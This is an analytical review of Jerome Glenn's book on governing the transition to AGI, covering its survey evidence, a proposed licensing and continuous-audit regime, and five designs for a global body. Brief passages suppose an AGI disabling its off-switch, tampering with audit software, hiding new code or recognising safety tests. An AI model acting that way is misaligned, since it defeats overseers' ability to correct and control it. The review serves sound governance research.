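# Jerome Glenn's "Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence"

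## The book and how its evidence was gathered

Jerome C. Glenn's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* is a book about how states and the United Nations could regulate artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that copes with unfamiliar problems as well as people do. De Gruyter Brill, an academic publisher, released the book of about 220 pages on 22 August 2025. Glenn proposes that states license the development and use of AGI, that a new UN agency certify their licensing procedures, and that software built into each system audit it continuously. The proposal draws on two studies, a 2023 collection of the views of 55 AI figures and an online expert survey from the end of that year.

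Glenn has led the Millennium Project, a non-profit think tank for futures research in Washington, since it began in 1996. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board*, he invented the Futures Wheel, a technique for charting the consequences of a change, in 1972. The think tank works through more than 70 Nodes, national or regional groups of people and institutions, which recruited many of the survey's participants. The Millennium Project (2026) counts over 4,500 experts who have taken part in its research. Glenn is also an advocate in the debate that the book describes. He chaired the expert panel on AGI convened by the council of former presidents of the UN General Assembly. The panel reported in May 2025, three months before the book came out.

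The book has four parts. Part 1 presents the views of the 55 in 21 chapters, each on one question, from how AGI might emerge to whether it should have rights. Part 2 contains possible regulations and designs for a global body, with the survey panel's ratings and comments. Part 3 is a scenario for 2050. Part 4 gives Glenn's recommendations, including a structure for the UN agency, and lists open problems such as energy and the growing centralization of power. Most of the text is behind a paywall, so the survey details given here come from the Millennium Project's free report *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), which covers the same twelve survey questions as Part 2.

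The scenario in Part 3, "If Humans were Free", imagines that by mid-century AGI has made possible what Glenn calls a self-actualization economy. It covers what lowers the cost of living, where people find new income, how work and economic culture change, and which new institutions deal with old problems. Part 4 adds advice on the future of work for governments, business and labour, scientists, educators and the arts. Unemployment is the underlying worry. In the slides *Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Glenn gave seven reasons why job losses from technology will be different this time. The last is that machines can learn how a person works and then do the work better. None of the twelve survey questions dealt with the scenario, so the panel's answers don't support it, and it is best read as Glenn's own picture of a good outcome.

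### Why Glenn wants separate rules for AGI

Glenn sorts AI into three types. Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) has limited purposes. He includes generative models in this type, along with tools that diagnose cancer or drive a car. AGI, as the Millennium Project defined it for the study, is a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on novel problems as well as humans or better. Given an objective, it could query data sources, telephone people and rewrite its code to gain an ability it lacked. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) sets its own goals and acts beyond human control and understanding.

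In *Why AGI Should be the World's Top Priority*, a 2025 essay, Glenn argued that ANI, AGI and ASI each need their own regulations. One reason is that earlier technologies did harm mainly when people misused them, whereas AGI could also do harm by acting independently, which rules for a tool and its user would not cover. The other is that Glenn expects ASI to grow out of AGI, and although nobody may be able to control directly how ASI emerges, states can still regulate how people create and use AGI. He compares ANI to young children, whose parents decide what they eat and wear; AGI to teenagers, over whom parents have some say; and ASI to adults, over whom parents have none. He argues that regulators should focus on the transition from ANI to AGI, just as parents who want to raise good adults focus on the transition to adolescence. The comparison rests on the large assumption that whatever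 regulators instil in AGI will survive in the ASI that develops from it.

The line between ANI and AGI is also hard to draw. Lambert Hogenhout, who headed data analytics at the UN Secretariat, was one of the 55 contributors to the report on the first study, the Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023). He expected people to reach AGI almost without noticing, because they keep adjusting their definitions. He observed that the generative tools of 2023 would once have counted as AGI.

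Glenn has since divided AGI into stages. In the May 2026 slides, early AGI equals or surpasses human intelligence in diverse cognitive tasks, and he added that by this definition "some say we have achieved AGI". Middle AGI can rewrite its own code and improve itself recursively. He estimated that it was two to five years away and warned that, without regulation, people might be unable to turn it off. Later AGI is the transition to ASI. The study's original definition requires that a system edit its own code, so it fits the middle stage, and a licensing law that used it would not require a licence for early AGI. The survey's participants had received a looser definition from the Millennium Project. Their invitation, *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (2023), described AGI as AI that can devise novel strategies for novel problems at or beyond the human level, and did not mention code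 or autonomy.

### Phase 1: the views of 55 people

For the first study, the Millennium Project's researchers reviewed articles, conference proceedings and online sources, wrote 22 questions and chose 55 "experts and thought leaders", mostly from the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Canada, the European Union and Russia. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and the Dubai Future Foundation paid for the work. Two of the 55, Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, are listed as affiliated with the institute. The list also includes the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, a doctoral student, a science fiction author and six anonymous contributors, including both people from Russian institutions.

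The Millennium Project has given conflicting accounts of how it obtained these views. In slides for its *27th Anniversary Planning Committee Meeting* (2023), it wrote that it had interviewed about 25 people and "documented another 30". In the press release *New Book Addresses Critical Challenges of Governing Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), it named Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Bill Gates as contributors "who responded to 22 critical questions". By August 2026 it was describing the material as interviews with all 55.

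The 2023 report supports the older account. According to its introduction, some people gave interviews, some wrote answers, and the researchers collected the views of others from their online statements. The list of contributors describes Altman as "via YouTube and OpenAI Blog". Musk's remarks come with links to YouTube videos. Gates's paragraph, in which he objects to a pause that would bind only "the good guys", has no source. Other entries are plainly second-hand too. The one for Eric Horvitz of Microsoft comes from a scientific paper he co-authored, and one of those for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who thinks AI development should stop, is a Twitter post. The answers to the question about arms races include one from ChatGPT, which is not one of the 55.

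Nothing in the report indicates that Musk, Altman or Gates saw the questions, and "responded" is the wrong word for Altman at least. This limits how much their names can add to the proposal, because a podcast remark that a researcher files under a question about governance is not an answer to that question, let alone approval of a UN agency. Other contributors clearly did have the questionnaire. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, refers in one answer to his own reply further down, and a retired OECD specialist in existential risk begins an answer with "Great question".

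Those who did answer disagreed widely on governance. Russell thought that a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would be a start, and that regulators would eventually need computer hardware that runs only certifiably safe code. Ben Goertzel, who heads SingularityNET, a network for decentralized AI, expected large corporations to capture heavy regulation and use it to shut out everyone else, while intelligence agencies ignored it. He put more trust in voluntary agreements among companies and researchers because these can change faster than treaties, though he expected companies to break them too. An anonymous respondent at the Russian Academy of Science saw no real possibility of a global governance model and warned that a design that looked neutral could quietly protect whichever country was ahead.

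The OECD specialist agreed with Russell about the danger but doubted that any existing institution was a good enough template, because nuclear plants, airlines and high-security laboratories all occasionally fail, and a single unaligned ASI could be fatal. The specialist thought the greatest risk of governing AGI was that someone would take over a powerful global regime and abuse it.

The researchers did not seek a majority for any design in Phase 1, and none emerged. They mainly used the answers to compile 41 possible requirements for AGI governance, and the wording of some items shows where they came from. Goertzel wanted an AGI with "rich self-reflective and compassionate capability", and that phrase became an item in the survey. Irakli Beridze, who leads a UN centre on AI and robotics, advised studying the verification mechanisms of the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons,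 and this became another item.

### Phase 2: the Real-Time Delphi

A Delphi is a survey in which experts see one another's anonymous judgements and arguments and may then revise their own. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the method in the late 1950s. In the conventional form, the organisers send out a questionnaire, summarise the answers, and use them to write the next questionnaire. Several rounds can take months.

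A Real-Time Delphi runs continuously instead of in rounds. As the Millennium Project describes the method, results update as responses arrive, so on each visit participants see their own answers beside the group's current position. In the AGI survey, participants entered an email address and an access code, filled in a few demographic questions, and answered whichever items they felt comfortable with. They could read what others had written and return as often as they liked to edit their own comments until the deadline. The Millennium Project promised not to attach names to answers.

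Theodore Gordon, a co-founder of the Millennium Project, pioneered the Real-Time Delphi. Gordon (2007), in *Energy forecasts using a “Roundless” approach to running a Delphi study*, described one of its first applications and found that it yielded rich information comparable to that of the slower conventional method, though this is the developer's own assessment of a single application. In a conventional Delphi, everyone reacts to the same summary at the same point, whereas someone who answers a Real-Time Delphi in the first week and never comes back has seen hardly any of the discussion. The 2024 report doesn't say how many people returned or changed their minds, so its percentages could reflect an exchange of arguments or mostly first impressions.

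The survey ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023. According to the Millennium Project, 338 people from 65 countries signed in, and 229 of them answered at least one question. They were asked to rate 41 possible requirements, mostly on the licensing of AGI and the rules for it, and five models of global governance. A final open question invited them to describe their own model. Between 179 and 190 people rated each of the five models. For the 41 requirements, the project published percentages but not the number of raters, so it is unclear how many people rated each one. The project counted 2,109 answers in all. If every rating was one answer, the five models account for 920 of them, which leaves fewer than 30 ratings for the average requirement. The project may instead have counted a whole page of items as one answer, in which case that average would be much higher. It is unclear from the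 report which method the project used.

Of the participants who gave their gender, 76% were men. By region the shares were as follows.

| Region | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Europe | 39% |
| North America | 22% |
| Latin America | 19% |
| Asia | 17% |
| Africa | 3% |
| Other | 1% |

These shares fit a total of about 306 people, so they probably describe most of those who signed in, not just the 229 who answered. Africa's 3% would then be nine people.

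The book's publisher gives the panel's reach as 47 countries, while the 2024 report gives 65. The two numbers seem to count different groups. People from 65 countries signed in, but the slightly more than 200 participants named in the report's appendix come from 47. Since the project had promised to list everyone who responded unless they objected, 47 is the better guide to where the answers came from. Sources also differ on the panel's size. Glenn's 2025 essay gives 299 panellists, which may be a slip for 229, and the Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026) gives 335 people.

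### What the panel's answers can show

The publisher also misdescribes the panel by advertising the thinking of "300 AGI experts". The organisers deliberately looked beyond AI research, on the reasonable grounds that trusted governance will also need politicians, international lawyers, diplomats, ethicists and futurists. Participants included Russell, people from a planetarium in Pamplona, an institute for clean water and the Icelandic parliament, and at least four members of the project's own AGI team, among them Glenn and Gordon. Four people can hardly change the percentages, but the recruitment could have a larger effect. Invitations went out through the Nodes and the project's other contacts, the access code was on the project's public website, and about a third of those who signed in answered no questions. The panel is not a sample of AI experts or any other population, so nobody can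 calculate from its answers what AI experts in general believe.

The written comments are more valuable than the percentages, because an argument can be strong even if only one person makes it. They also show that participants used the scale differently. One gave the top score to monitoring early signs of ASI, mainly to make discussion of the subject more likely. Another liked the idea of UN software inside every AGI but lowered the score to 7 because it seemed unrealistic. The published percentages therefore combine scores used as a kind of vote with scores that mix approval and a forecast.

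The panel also could not observe whether a design would work, because no AGI licence or UN AGI agency existed. In Phase 1, Yudong Yang of Alibaba's research institute had suggested that governance trials in a controlled setting could expose problems early, but cautioned that their lessons might not apply to AGI. The project next wrote five scenarios reaching to 2035, which it published in August 2026. Scenarios can reveal weaknesses that a designer overlooked, but they don't test whether a design would work, because their writers decide what happens.

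Four of the first six questions asked what a UN AGI agency should include in its design or in its certification of national licences, and none of the six asked whether there should be such an agency. A participant who thought the UN unfit for the task could still give an off-switch ten out of ten. High marks for individual requirements are therefore evidence that the panel liked those safeguards, but much weaker evidence that it wanted the system Glenn fits them into.

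## How the proposed licensing and audit system would work

In its 2024 report, the Millennium Project turned the survey's requirements into lists of duties for developers, governments, the UN and users. The lists have no timetable, but an example shows roughly what order the duties would come in. Suppose a Canadian company has built an AGI to run a group of hospitals by scheduling operations, ordering drugs and monitoring patients.

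### Getting a licence

The company first proves to an independent auditor that the AGI is safe and aligned, meaning that its aims match recognised values such as those of UNESCO and the OECD. The auditor also examines the AGI's training data to catch biases and make sure that the data instils shared human values. The government checks the company's computer security and staff vetting.

A sceptical auditor could stop the process here, but it is unclear who the auditors would be. When the Millennium Project collected expert views in 2023, Irakli Beridze, of the UN centre on AI and robotics, said that a new international organisation would have to certify both the auditing firms and their software. The 2024 list of UN duties doesn't include this certification.

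If the audit succeeds, the Canadian government grants the licence. It also sets criteria for when the AGI may act alone and passes a law on who is liable for harm. Glenn wants licences for both the development and the use of AGI, so the hospitals would presumably need a licence too. States have no model law to copy yet. In May 2026, Glenn was still proposing that the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, form a committee to write one.

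The UN agency then certifies Canada's licensing procedure, so it would study Canada's rules and not the hospital system itself. Elsewhere in the 2024 report, however, the developer must prove safety before "UN certification of a national license", which suggests that the agency would approve every licence. That could mean far more work, because there are about 200 states but there could be any number of AGIs. It is also unclear what would happen to a state that the agency refused to certify. One panellist thought that investors, company boards and governments would insist on an international mark of approval, in which case the agency could have influence even without the power to compel anyone.

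### Running under a licence

Once the hospitals switch the AGI on, built-in software audits it continuously. The national agency is linked to both this software and the UN agency. If the AGI does something harmful or unexpected that its utility function (the formal statement of its goals) does not cover, the software pauses it and triggers an evaluation of what went wrong. The AGI must also have an off-switch that it cannot disable, and it must shut down when it breaks its operating rules.

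The hospitals keep a log of how they use the AGI, like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators can reconstruct a decision and the factors behind it. Officially authorised third parties carry out unannounced inspections and tests to check whether the company still meets the terms of its licence. The UN agency can also look at the AGI's code at random to review its ethics, provided it protects the company's intellectual property. One panellist expected some countries to reject this and suggested that national agencies examine the code and report to the UN.

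If the company becomes a serious repeat offender, Canada and the UN agency can intercept its chip deliveries and restrict its electricity. The lists include no fines or procedure for withdrawing a licence, though one panellist recommended following the example of medicines, which regulators monitor after approval and can take off the market. A penalty for repeat offenders could also come too late, since the proposal is based on the fear that people may be unable to recover from the first serious failure.

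### Why the audit has to be continuous

The continuous audit comes from *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities* (2023), which Glenn wrote for the European Commission before either study. An ordinary certificate is useful because the product stays the same after the inspection. An AGI that rewrites its own code may be a different system within weeks, so an annual audit like that of a company's accounts would soon be out of date. Glenn concluded that audit software would have to be part of the AGI and evolve with it.

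In the same paper he wanted a treaty that would let Interpol freeze any AGI that had no licence or that kept running after failing an audit. Interpol does not appear in the 2024 lists, which rely instead on the built-in software and on unspecified people with access to the off-switch.

The rule that the software should pause the AGI probably also comes from Glenn. His 2023 paper includes a pause command that would let people trace a bad decision and patch the AGI, and he warned that patches could build up and cause new anomalies. The passage in the 2023 expert views closest to the survey's wording is an answer from ChatGPT that repeats this warning almost word for word. The panel was therefore approving Glenn's idea, and its approval doesn't show that an expert had arrived at the rule independently.

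Experts disagreed on whether a continuous audit is feasible and what it should cover. Ben Goertzel of SingularityNET told the Millennium Project that auditing continuously was a technical problem but "not an incredibly hard" one. His company TrueAGI was working on it, so he had relevant experience and a commercial interest. Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, would audit how people use AI systems but not research, because limiting research could delay better alignment methods. In the hospital example, her auditors would mainly examine what the AGI does on the wards.

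The built-in audit software would have a harder job than the governor that stops an engine from running too fast, to which one panellist compared it. A governor only has to measure speed, but the software has to recognise a harmful action that nobody anticipated, in a system at least as capable as a person. Software much simpler than the AGI could easily miss such an action, and software of similar ability might need its own auditor. The AGI might also tamper with the software or, as Glenn feared, hide its newly written code. In one of his 2023 scenarios, only another AGI can keep up with the AGIs it helps govern, which leaves open who would audit that AGI.

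Another panellist's simpler solution was to run the AGI in a controlled environment where it could not change its own code or training data and could only suggest improvements for its developers to consider in the next release. Auditors could then examine each release before the hospitals installed it, which would remove Glenn's main reason for a continuous audit. Developers would have to give up rapid self-improvement, which may be what some of them want most. The restriction could also have a perverse legal effect, because a system that cannot edit its own code falls outside the study's definition of AGI and might not need a licence.

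### How the panel rated the requirements

The Millennium Project published the share of respondents who rated each of the 41 requirements 9 or 10 out of 10. These are the results for the main parts of the system.

| Requirement | Rated 9 or 10 |
|---|---|
| An AGI cannot disable its off-switch or prevent human intervention | 75% |
| An AGI identifies itself as AI, never as a person | 74% |
| Unauthorised people or machines cannot operate or change an AGI | 73% |
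| People and automatic systems can turn off an AGI that breaks its operating rules | 70% |
| The developer proves safety in the initial audit | 57% |
| Built-in software pauses an AGI after an unexpected action | 55% |
| The developer proves alignment with international values | 50% |
| Auditors examine the training material | 49% |
| Third parties carry out unannounced inspections | 47% |
| The UN certifies national procedures that include continuous audits | 44% |
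| The UN agency has random access to an AGI's code | 40% |
| States have licensing procedures for AGI | 39% |
| Authorities can cut off chips and electricity to serious repeat offenders | 38% |
| Users keep a log like a flight recorder | 33% |
| Every AGI contains UN governance software | 33% |
| Embedded software links the UN agency to all AGIs and national systems for real-time audits | 29% |

The median for all 41 was 51%. Respondents rated rules for the AGI's own behaviour highest and the institutions that would enforce them much lower. National licensing, the basis of the entire system, got only 39%. One participant rated rules such as self-identification higher because they were clear and applied only to the AGI, and thought building limits into the machine was more realistic. A high rating doesn't always mean a rule is workable. Asimov's three laws of robotics got 60%, although another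 participant pointed out that Asimov invented them as a plot device and repeatedly made fun of how badly they worked.

The real-time audit scored 29% in the panel's ratings, and only one requirement, learning from the verification of weapons treaties, scored lower. Yet the design depends on this audit more than on any other mechanism, because without it a licence covers only the version of the AGI that the auditor saw. The Millennium Project still recommends the audit, but its lists include nearly everything the panel rated, with no minimum score, so an item's inclusion does not mean that the panel selected it.

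The low score may be partly a reaction to the UN's role. The item linked a UN agency directly to every AGI in the world. Continuous audits within national licensing scored higher, at 44%, as did the self-pausing software, at 55%. The project's recommendations connected the embedded software to national governments, and those governments to the UN agency, which may be more acceptable. They also weakened the proposal for UN software in every AGI to something the agency should "consider". Still, fewer than half of the respondents gave top marks to continuous audits under national control. Some doubted that real-time monitoring was possible in a democracy, and others wanted the embedded software to be voluntary.

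### Proving that an AGI is safe

The audit before licensing requires a proof that nobody knows how to give. One panellist called safety essential but "too vague at present", and another could not see what would count as proof of alignment when people cannot establish it even among themselves. A third called provable AGI a fantasy. The training material is about as hard to check, because it may contain trillions of tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) and cultures disagree about which values it should include.

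The panel's best reply was that regulators could start with a narrower requirement by defining red lines, such as self-replication or advice to terrorists on biological weapons, and requiring formal proof that an AGI will not cross them. This would replace a general promise of safety with specific claims that an auditor could at least try to test. In the 2023 answers collected by the Millennium Project, Stuart Russell went further and wanted proof that safety properties persist as a system evolves. If that was too difficult, he wanted to restrict AI to types for which such proofs are possible, such as a system that only answers yes or no, by sound logical or probabilistic reasoning. Such a system might help a doctor with a diagnosis but could not run a hospital, so Russell's approach would make licensing more credible by excluding much of what companies want to sell.

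Testing is the obvious substitute for proof, but evaluators in 2026 found that models often recognise safety tests, so good behaviour in an audit before licensing is weaker evidence of how they will behave afterwards. Glenn had asked in 2023 whether anyone could prevent an algorithm from knowing how it is evaluated. This also supports continuous audits, which let auditors observe the AGI at work in the hospitals, though they may discover a problem only after it has harmed a patient.

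### Switching off and keeping logs

The off-switch was the panel's favourite safeguard, but turning off an AGI that runs hospitals could kill people. Several panellists raised this problem, and one mentioned health services. They also warned that someone could trigger the switch by mistake or use it as a weapon. One panellist suggested switching off separate modules instead of the whole AGI. A hospital could then stop the AGI from ordering drugs but keep it monitoring patients. This works only if the fault is confined to one module and staff can do that module's job. A licence could require hospitals to practise running without the AGI, but the 2024 lists contain no such condition.

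The panel disagreed about the logs. A supporter noted that investigators had much more trouble determining the causes of air crashes before aircraft carried flight recorders. A critic called the logs "an open door for privacy violations", and another participant asked which users would actually keep them and who would receive the data. In a hospital, a log detailed enough to reconstruct a decision would contain a patient's medical history.

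In 2023, Glenn originally proposed a narrower log that would record changes to the AGI's neural network, "not all activity", along with data for recreating a decision at the time of an error. That would expose less about patients, but investigators would have little to study if nobody noticed the error until months later. As a compromise, the hospital might keep the full log and let investigators see it only after an incident. The project has not settled who would store the logs, how long they would keep them, or who could read them.

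### Secret developers and military systems

Embedded software can audit only the systems that contain it. A developer who never applies for a licence escapes the audit, the log and the inspections. Lambert Hogenhout, of the UN Secretariat, told the Millennium Project that people could create AI "more or less unnoticeably", because the hardware and published methods are far easier to get than the materials for a nuclear programme. A panellist in the 2024 report feared that compulsory registration would push developers to work in secret, and proposed offering early access to the best chips and research to those who accept monitoring. This could attract companies that depend on imported chips, but it would do little about a state that makes its own or a criminal group that has stolen a finished model.

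Cutting off chips and power also works only if the authorities know who the offender is. One panellist objected that the UN has no mandate for such action and would need much wider international policing powers. Another expected black markets. National governments already control electricity supplies and customs, so they could do more than the UN if they want to stop the developer and are not funding the project themselves.

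That last possibility is serious because all six questions about requirements covered only nonmilitary AGI. Two-thirds of respondents gave the UN agency top marks for its ability to deter AGI arms races, but the licences it would certify exclude the systems most likely to be in such a race. One panellist saw this as a contradiction. Another expected AGI to emerge first from unregulated military research and spread from there, which would leave the agency ineffective. The boundary between military and nonmilitary AGI would also be hard to police, since an army could use the Canadian company's hospital software to organise its field hospitals or supply lines, and a government could move a civilian project into its defence ministry to avoid inspection.

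A third panellist proposed a parallel military programme under the UN Security Council, which could give it legal authority that a civilian agency would lack. But the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, could each veto any measure that restricted their own programmes.

### What would trigger the need for a licence

A licensing law also has to specify which systems need a licence. Glenn wrote in 2023 that people should not confuse AGI with general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, and in his 2025 essay he placed AI agents in a "grey area" between narrow and general AI. As of late 2026, AI agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. These systems arguably meet every part of the study's definition of AGI except the ability to edit their own code.

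Even that exception is open to dispute. AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, including code that helps to build later models. A company could argue that a model which works on its successor is not editing itself, and so needs no licence. A strict regulator could reply that the distinction doesn't matter in practice if each generation of AI improves the next. If the company's argument won, licensing would begin only with what Glenn calls middle AGI, which people might be unable to turn off.

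Release to the public would be easier for a regulator to observe. In a January essay, Glenn (2026) wrote that national licensing and a UN agency must be in place before AGI "is released on the Internet". But a company could use an AGI internally for months before releasing it, and Glenn also wants to license development. A company would need a development licence before its AGI exists, when it has no finished system to prove safe. States would probably need to issue separate permits for training a system and for using it, and require different evidence for each. The 2024 requirements mostly fit the permit for use. In 2023 Glenn had asked how anyone could verify, before an audit, that developers were building a system according to the rules, and the 2024 lists don't include a way to do this.

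Computing power could serve as an earlier trigger. Jaan Tallinn, of the Future of Life Institute, told the Millennium Project that there was a trade-off between how sophisticated criteria are and how easy they are to enforce. He favoured limiting the number of operations a developer may use for an opaque AI system, because auditors can measure it. A regulator could apply such a limit before training starts, without deciding whether the result will be AGI. But developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing, and Goertzel expected that a given level of intelligence would need fewer and fewer computers. A fixed limit would therefore miss more capable systems every year.

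Glenn's May 2026 slides also include four conditions from the head of Microsoft AI for shutting a system down: it can rewrite its own code to improve itself, set its own goals, acquire resources and act autonomously, all without human involvement. These are more specific than a comparison with human intelligence, but a system should need a licence long before it meets all four. A more practical law might use computing power to decide which systems regulators must test, and use the test results to decide which need a licence. Glenn's 2025 essay called for a UN convention with risk tiers and "tripwires" for AGI development. Such a convention could include this scheme, but he gave no thresholds for the tiers or the tripwires.

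## Five designs for a global body and how the panel rated them

If states license AGI, some global body still has to make sure that one country's licence counts in another. In its 2023 survey, the Millennium Project gave the panel five designs for such a body and asked how effective each would be, from "very low" to "very high" with "50/50" in the middle. Each design was a single sentence that didn't mention budgets or voting, so participants had to imagine most of each design themselves.

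### The five designs

The top-rated design was a TransInstitution, Glenn's word for a body that governments, businesses, academics and non-governmental organisations run jointly. Of the panelists who rated it, 51% expected its effectiveness to be high or very high. The body would use a set of narrow AI systems, each carrying out particular governance tasks and reporting continually to people in the body and in national agencies. Its members would hold the power, and they might include the companies that build AGI.

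One supporter called it much more realistic than the alternatives, given how the international system works. The best objection came from a panellist who argued that the narrow AI could at most calculate well-defined indicators, because judging whether an AGI has broken a constraint may mean judging whether it has violated an ethical principle. Another panellist liked the idea but wondered which humans could keep up with reports on millions of AGIs, and compared the job to one person handling all the world's air traffic control.

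The next design, at 47%, was a UN AGI Agency that shares some tasks with the International Telecommunication Union, the World Trade Organization and the UN Development Programme. Member states would hold the power. The survey didn't specify how they would divide the work, though the telecommunication body already sets technical standards and the development body works with poorer countries. One panellist thought nations would trust this arrangement more than a multi-stakeholder body or any other design. Critics said these organisations are too bureaucratic and political to adapt quickly enough to AI. A more sympathetic participant wanted time limits for decisions and rules for handling disagreements between members.

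The third design is hardly a global body, since AGI would emerge from the interactions of many developers and nobody would own it, "like no one owns the Internet". The survey named SingularityNET, Ben Goertzel's network, as an example. Power would be spread among the developers, at least in theory. The design received a high or very high rating from 45% of respondents. The best argument for it was that open development is visible to everyone, so people can quickly devise countermeasures to misuse. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Goertzel also argues that an open, decentralised approach is the best way to avoid disaster, although the version he recommends uses technology from his own projects.

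One panellist objected that "no ownership means no accountability". Another expected a class system among AGIs, with many open and trustworthy ones that have no power individually and numerous corporate or government ones with enormous power to act. Several thought decentralised development would happen whatever governments did. Some of the high ratings may therefore reflect a belief that it can't be stopped, which is a poor reason to recommend it as a form of governance.

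The fourth design would put the most powerful chips for training and running AI into a limited number of computing centres under international supervision. A treaty would give all its members equal access. The supervisors would have more direct power than in any other design, since they could refuse a developer the computing it needs. This design got 42%. The best argument for it came from a panellist who wanted to limit the resources for making AGI, as states do with uranium enrichment. David Wood, a futurist who co-chairs the Millennium Project's UK Node, makes a related point in *The biggest blockages to successful governance of advanced AI* (2025), a review of Glenn's book on his blog, dw2. He writes that only a few companies provide the unique services needed to make cutting-edge chips, and that small laboratories are unlikely to have enough computing to reach a breakthrough first.

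The objections were mostly practical. Companies would lose profits, governments would have to give up an advantage to a third party, and the centres would be tempting targets for hackers. A host country might also use its own laws to demand access, which would make countries' rights under the treaty less equal. One participant preferred tracking chip sales and energy use and leaving the chips where they are.

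Another panellist argued that anyone with a good gaming computer could already develop AI. That exaggerates the case for the largest models, but the underlying worry has become more serious. Anyone with powerful enough hardware can download an open-weight model and run it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best of them was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Supervising only the companies with closed models would therefore give the world a few extra months. The treaty would also have to bind the developers of open models, including the Chinese company behind the leading one, before they released their models, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

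The last design, at 41%, was a UN AI agency with one division for ANI and another just for AGI. States would again hold the power, but the two divisions would have to agree on which of them was responsible for a system. One panellist supported the split, arguing that legislators can regulate the use of ANI because it is a tool, but would have to consult AGIs and reach agreements with them because they are more like people. There is also a more practical argument for the split. Wood wrote in his review that discussions of today's AI repeatedly lead people to put off questions about AGI for months or years. A division that worked only on AGI could not put those questions off so easily.

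Most commenters thought the boundary between the divisions was too unclear. They expected rivalry and disputes over borderline systems, and one suggested a single division with both kinds of expert. In *Dateline*, Wood's (2024) fictional account of failed AI governance, separate groups for narrow and general AI become silos that opponents of regulation can outmanoeuvre more easily. The survey also placed frontier models, the most advanced systems available, in the ANI division. These are the models most likely to turn into AGI, so the AGI division would have nothing to supervise until someone decided that one of them had become AGI.

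### How much the ranking means

The Millennium Project published how many people chose each rating, so readers can check how firm the ranking is. The averages below count "very low" as 1 and "very high" as 5.

| Design | High or very high | Published share | Low or very low | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransInstitution with narrow AI | 90 of 179 | 51% | 20% | 3.43 |
| UN AGI Agency with other UN bodies and the WTO | 85 of 184 | 47% | 24% | 3.29 |
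| Decentralised AGI that no one owns | 84 of 187 | 45% | 25% | 3.26 |
| Supervised computing centres | 75 of 180 | 42% | 36% | 3.07 |
| UN agency with ANI and AGI divisions | 78 of 190 | 41% | 26% | 3.16 |

The TransInstitution's 51% is the sum of two rounded percentages. The exact figure is 50.3%, a narrow majority, since 90 people rated it high or very high and 89 did not. Rounding also raised the UN agency's figure from 46.2% to 47%.

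The gap between these two designs is about 4 percentage points. To see how easily chance could produce such a gap, suppose that two separate random samples had rated them. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would typically vary from one pair of samples to another, is

√(0.503 × 0.497 / 179 + 0.462 × 0.538 / 184) ≈ 0.052,

or about 5 points. The gap is smaller than that, so it is weak evidence that the panel preferred the TransInstitution. Even the gap between the TransInstitution and the two-division agency, about 9 points, is only 1.8 standard errors. Statisticians usually want about 2 before they take a difference seriously, and they would want more here, because the largest gap among five designs is bound to look impressive.

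The standard error of 5 points is only a rough guide, because the panel was not a random sample and largely the same people rated every design. If people who liked one design also tended to like the others, the real standard error would be smaller. The published totals don't show whether they did, or how many people preferred one design to another, but the Millennium Project could find out both from the individual answers.

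The bottom of the ranking depends on the scoring method. By average rating, the supervised computing centres come last and the two-division agency moves up to fourth. The centres divided the panel most, with 25 "very high" ratings, as many as each of the two UN agencies, but also 64 low or very low ones, far more than any other design. The order of the questions may also have affected the ratings. The panel was asked about the TransInstitution third, after the UN agency and the computing centres, and even one of its critics called it "better than the other two". People who compared it with those two unpopular proposals might have rated it lower if they had seen it first.

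No design had clear majority support, and the UN-led agency did not come first, so Glenn can't use the ratings as a mandate for it. But the ratings don't show that the panel rejected the UN, since fewer than a quarter rated that agency low or very low.

### The UN agency Glenn recommends

This agency is nevertheless the only design with its own section in the book's concluding part. Pages 169 to 172 cover the structure and management of a potential UN AGI Agency, but they are behind the paywall. The free 2024 report lists duties for the agency but gives no voting rules, budget or plan of its departments.

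Apart from certifying national licensing, the agency would watch for early signs of ASI, warn member states and suggest responses. It would write protocols for how AGIs from different countries and companies interact. It should also be able to govern decentralised AGI as well as government and corporate systems, which brings part of the third design under UN authority. The only detail about who would run it is that the management should include AGI experts and ethicists from both the public and private sectors. Sixty percent of respondents rated that 9 or 10 out of 10.

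Some panellists proposed the missing structure themselves. One suggested a governing board of governments and non-governmental representatives, with a council of technical experts, a council for the software industry and an independent board of AI evaluators around the world. Another wanted majority rule, no vetoes, and rules that expire after a fixed time. A third would let the agency act only where citizens, civil society and states could not regulate themselves. These proposals differ in how much power they give the agency. An agency that can outvote the United States or China is much more powerful than one that helps when asked, so either country would be less likely to join it.

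In his 2025 essay, Glenn called for a "UN multi-stakeholder AGI agency", which sounds like a cross between the TransInstitution and the UN-led design. It might combine the TransInstitution's wider membership with the UN's legitimacy, but it might also combine their weaknesses, with company representatives taking part and diplomats slowing the work. The panel never rated this combination, so the 51% and the 47% are not evidence for it.

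In a separate proposal, *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence*, Bullock (2025) considered a world with a single AGI, controlled mainly by an international agency. The UN, the IEEE (an association of engineers), and a coalition of governments and companies would support the agency. Bullock listed ten challenges for his idea, including centralization of power and resistance from the private sector. Glenn's agency would certify the rules under which others run their AGIs, so it would hold much less power, but it would have to deal with many competing systems.

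In *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, late in 2025, Glenn asked supporters to lobby their governments for national licensing and for a General Assembly meeting that would lead to an international agency. He wanted all of this done within three years. In May 2026, the Millennium Project (2026) was still discussing a draft resolution for a study of whether a UN agency was feasible.

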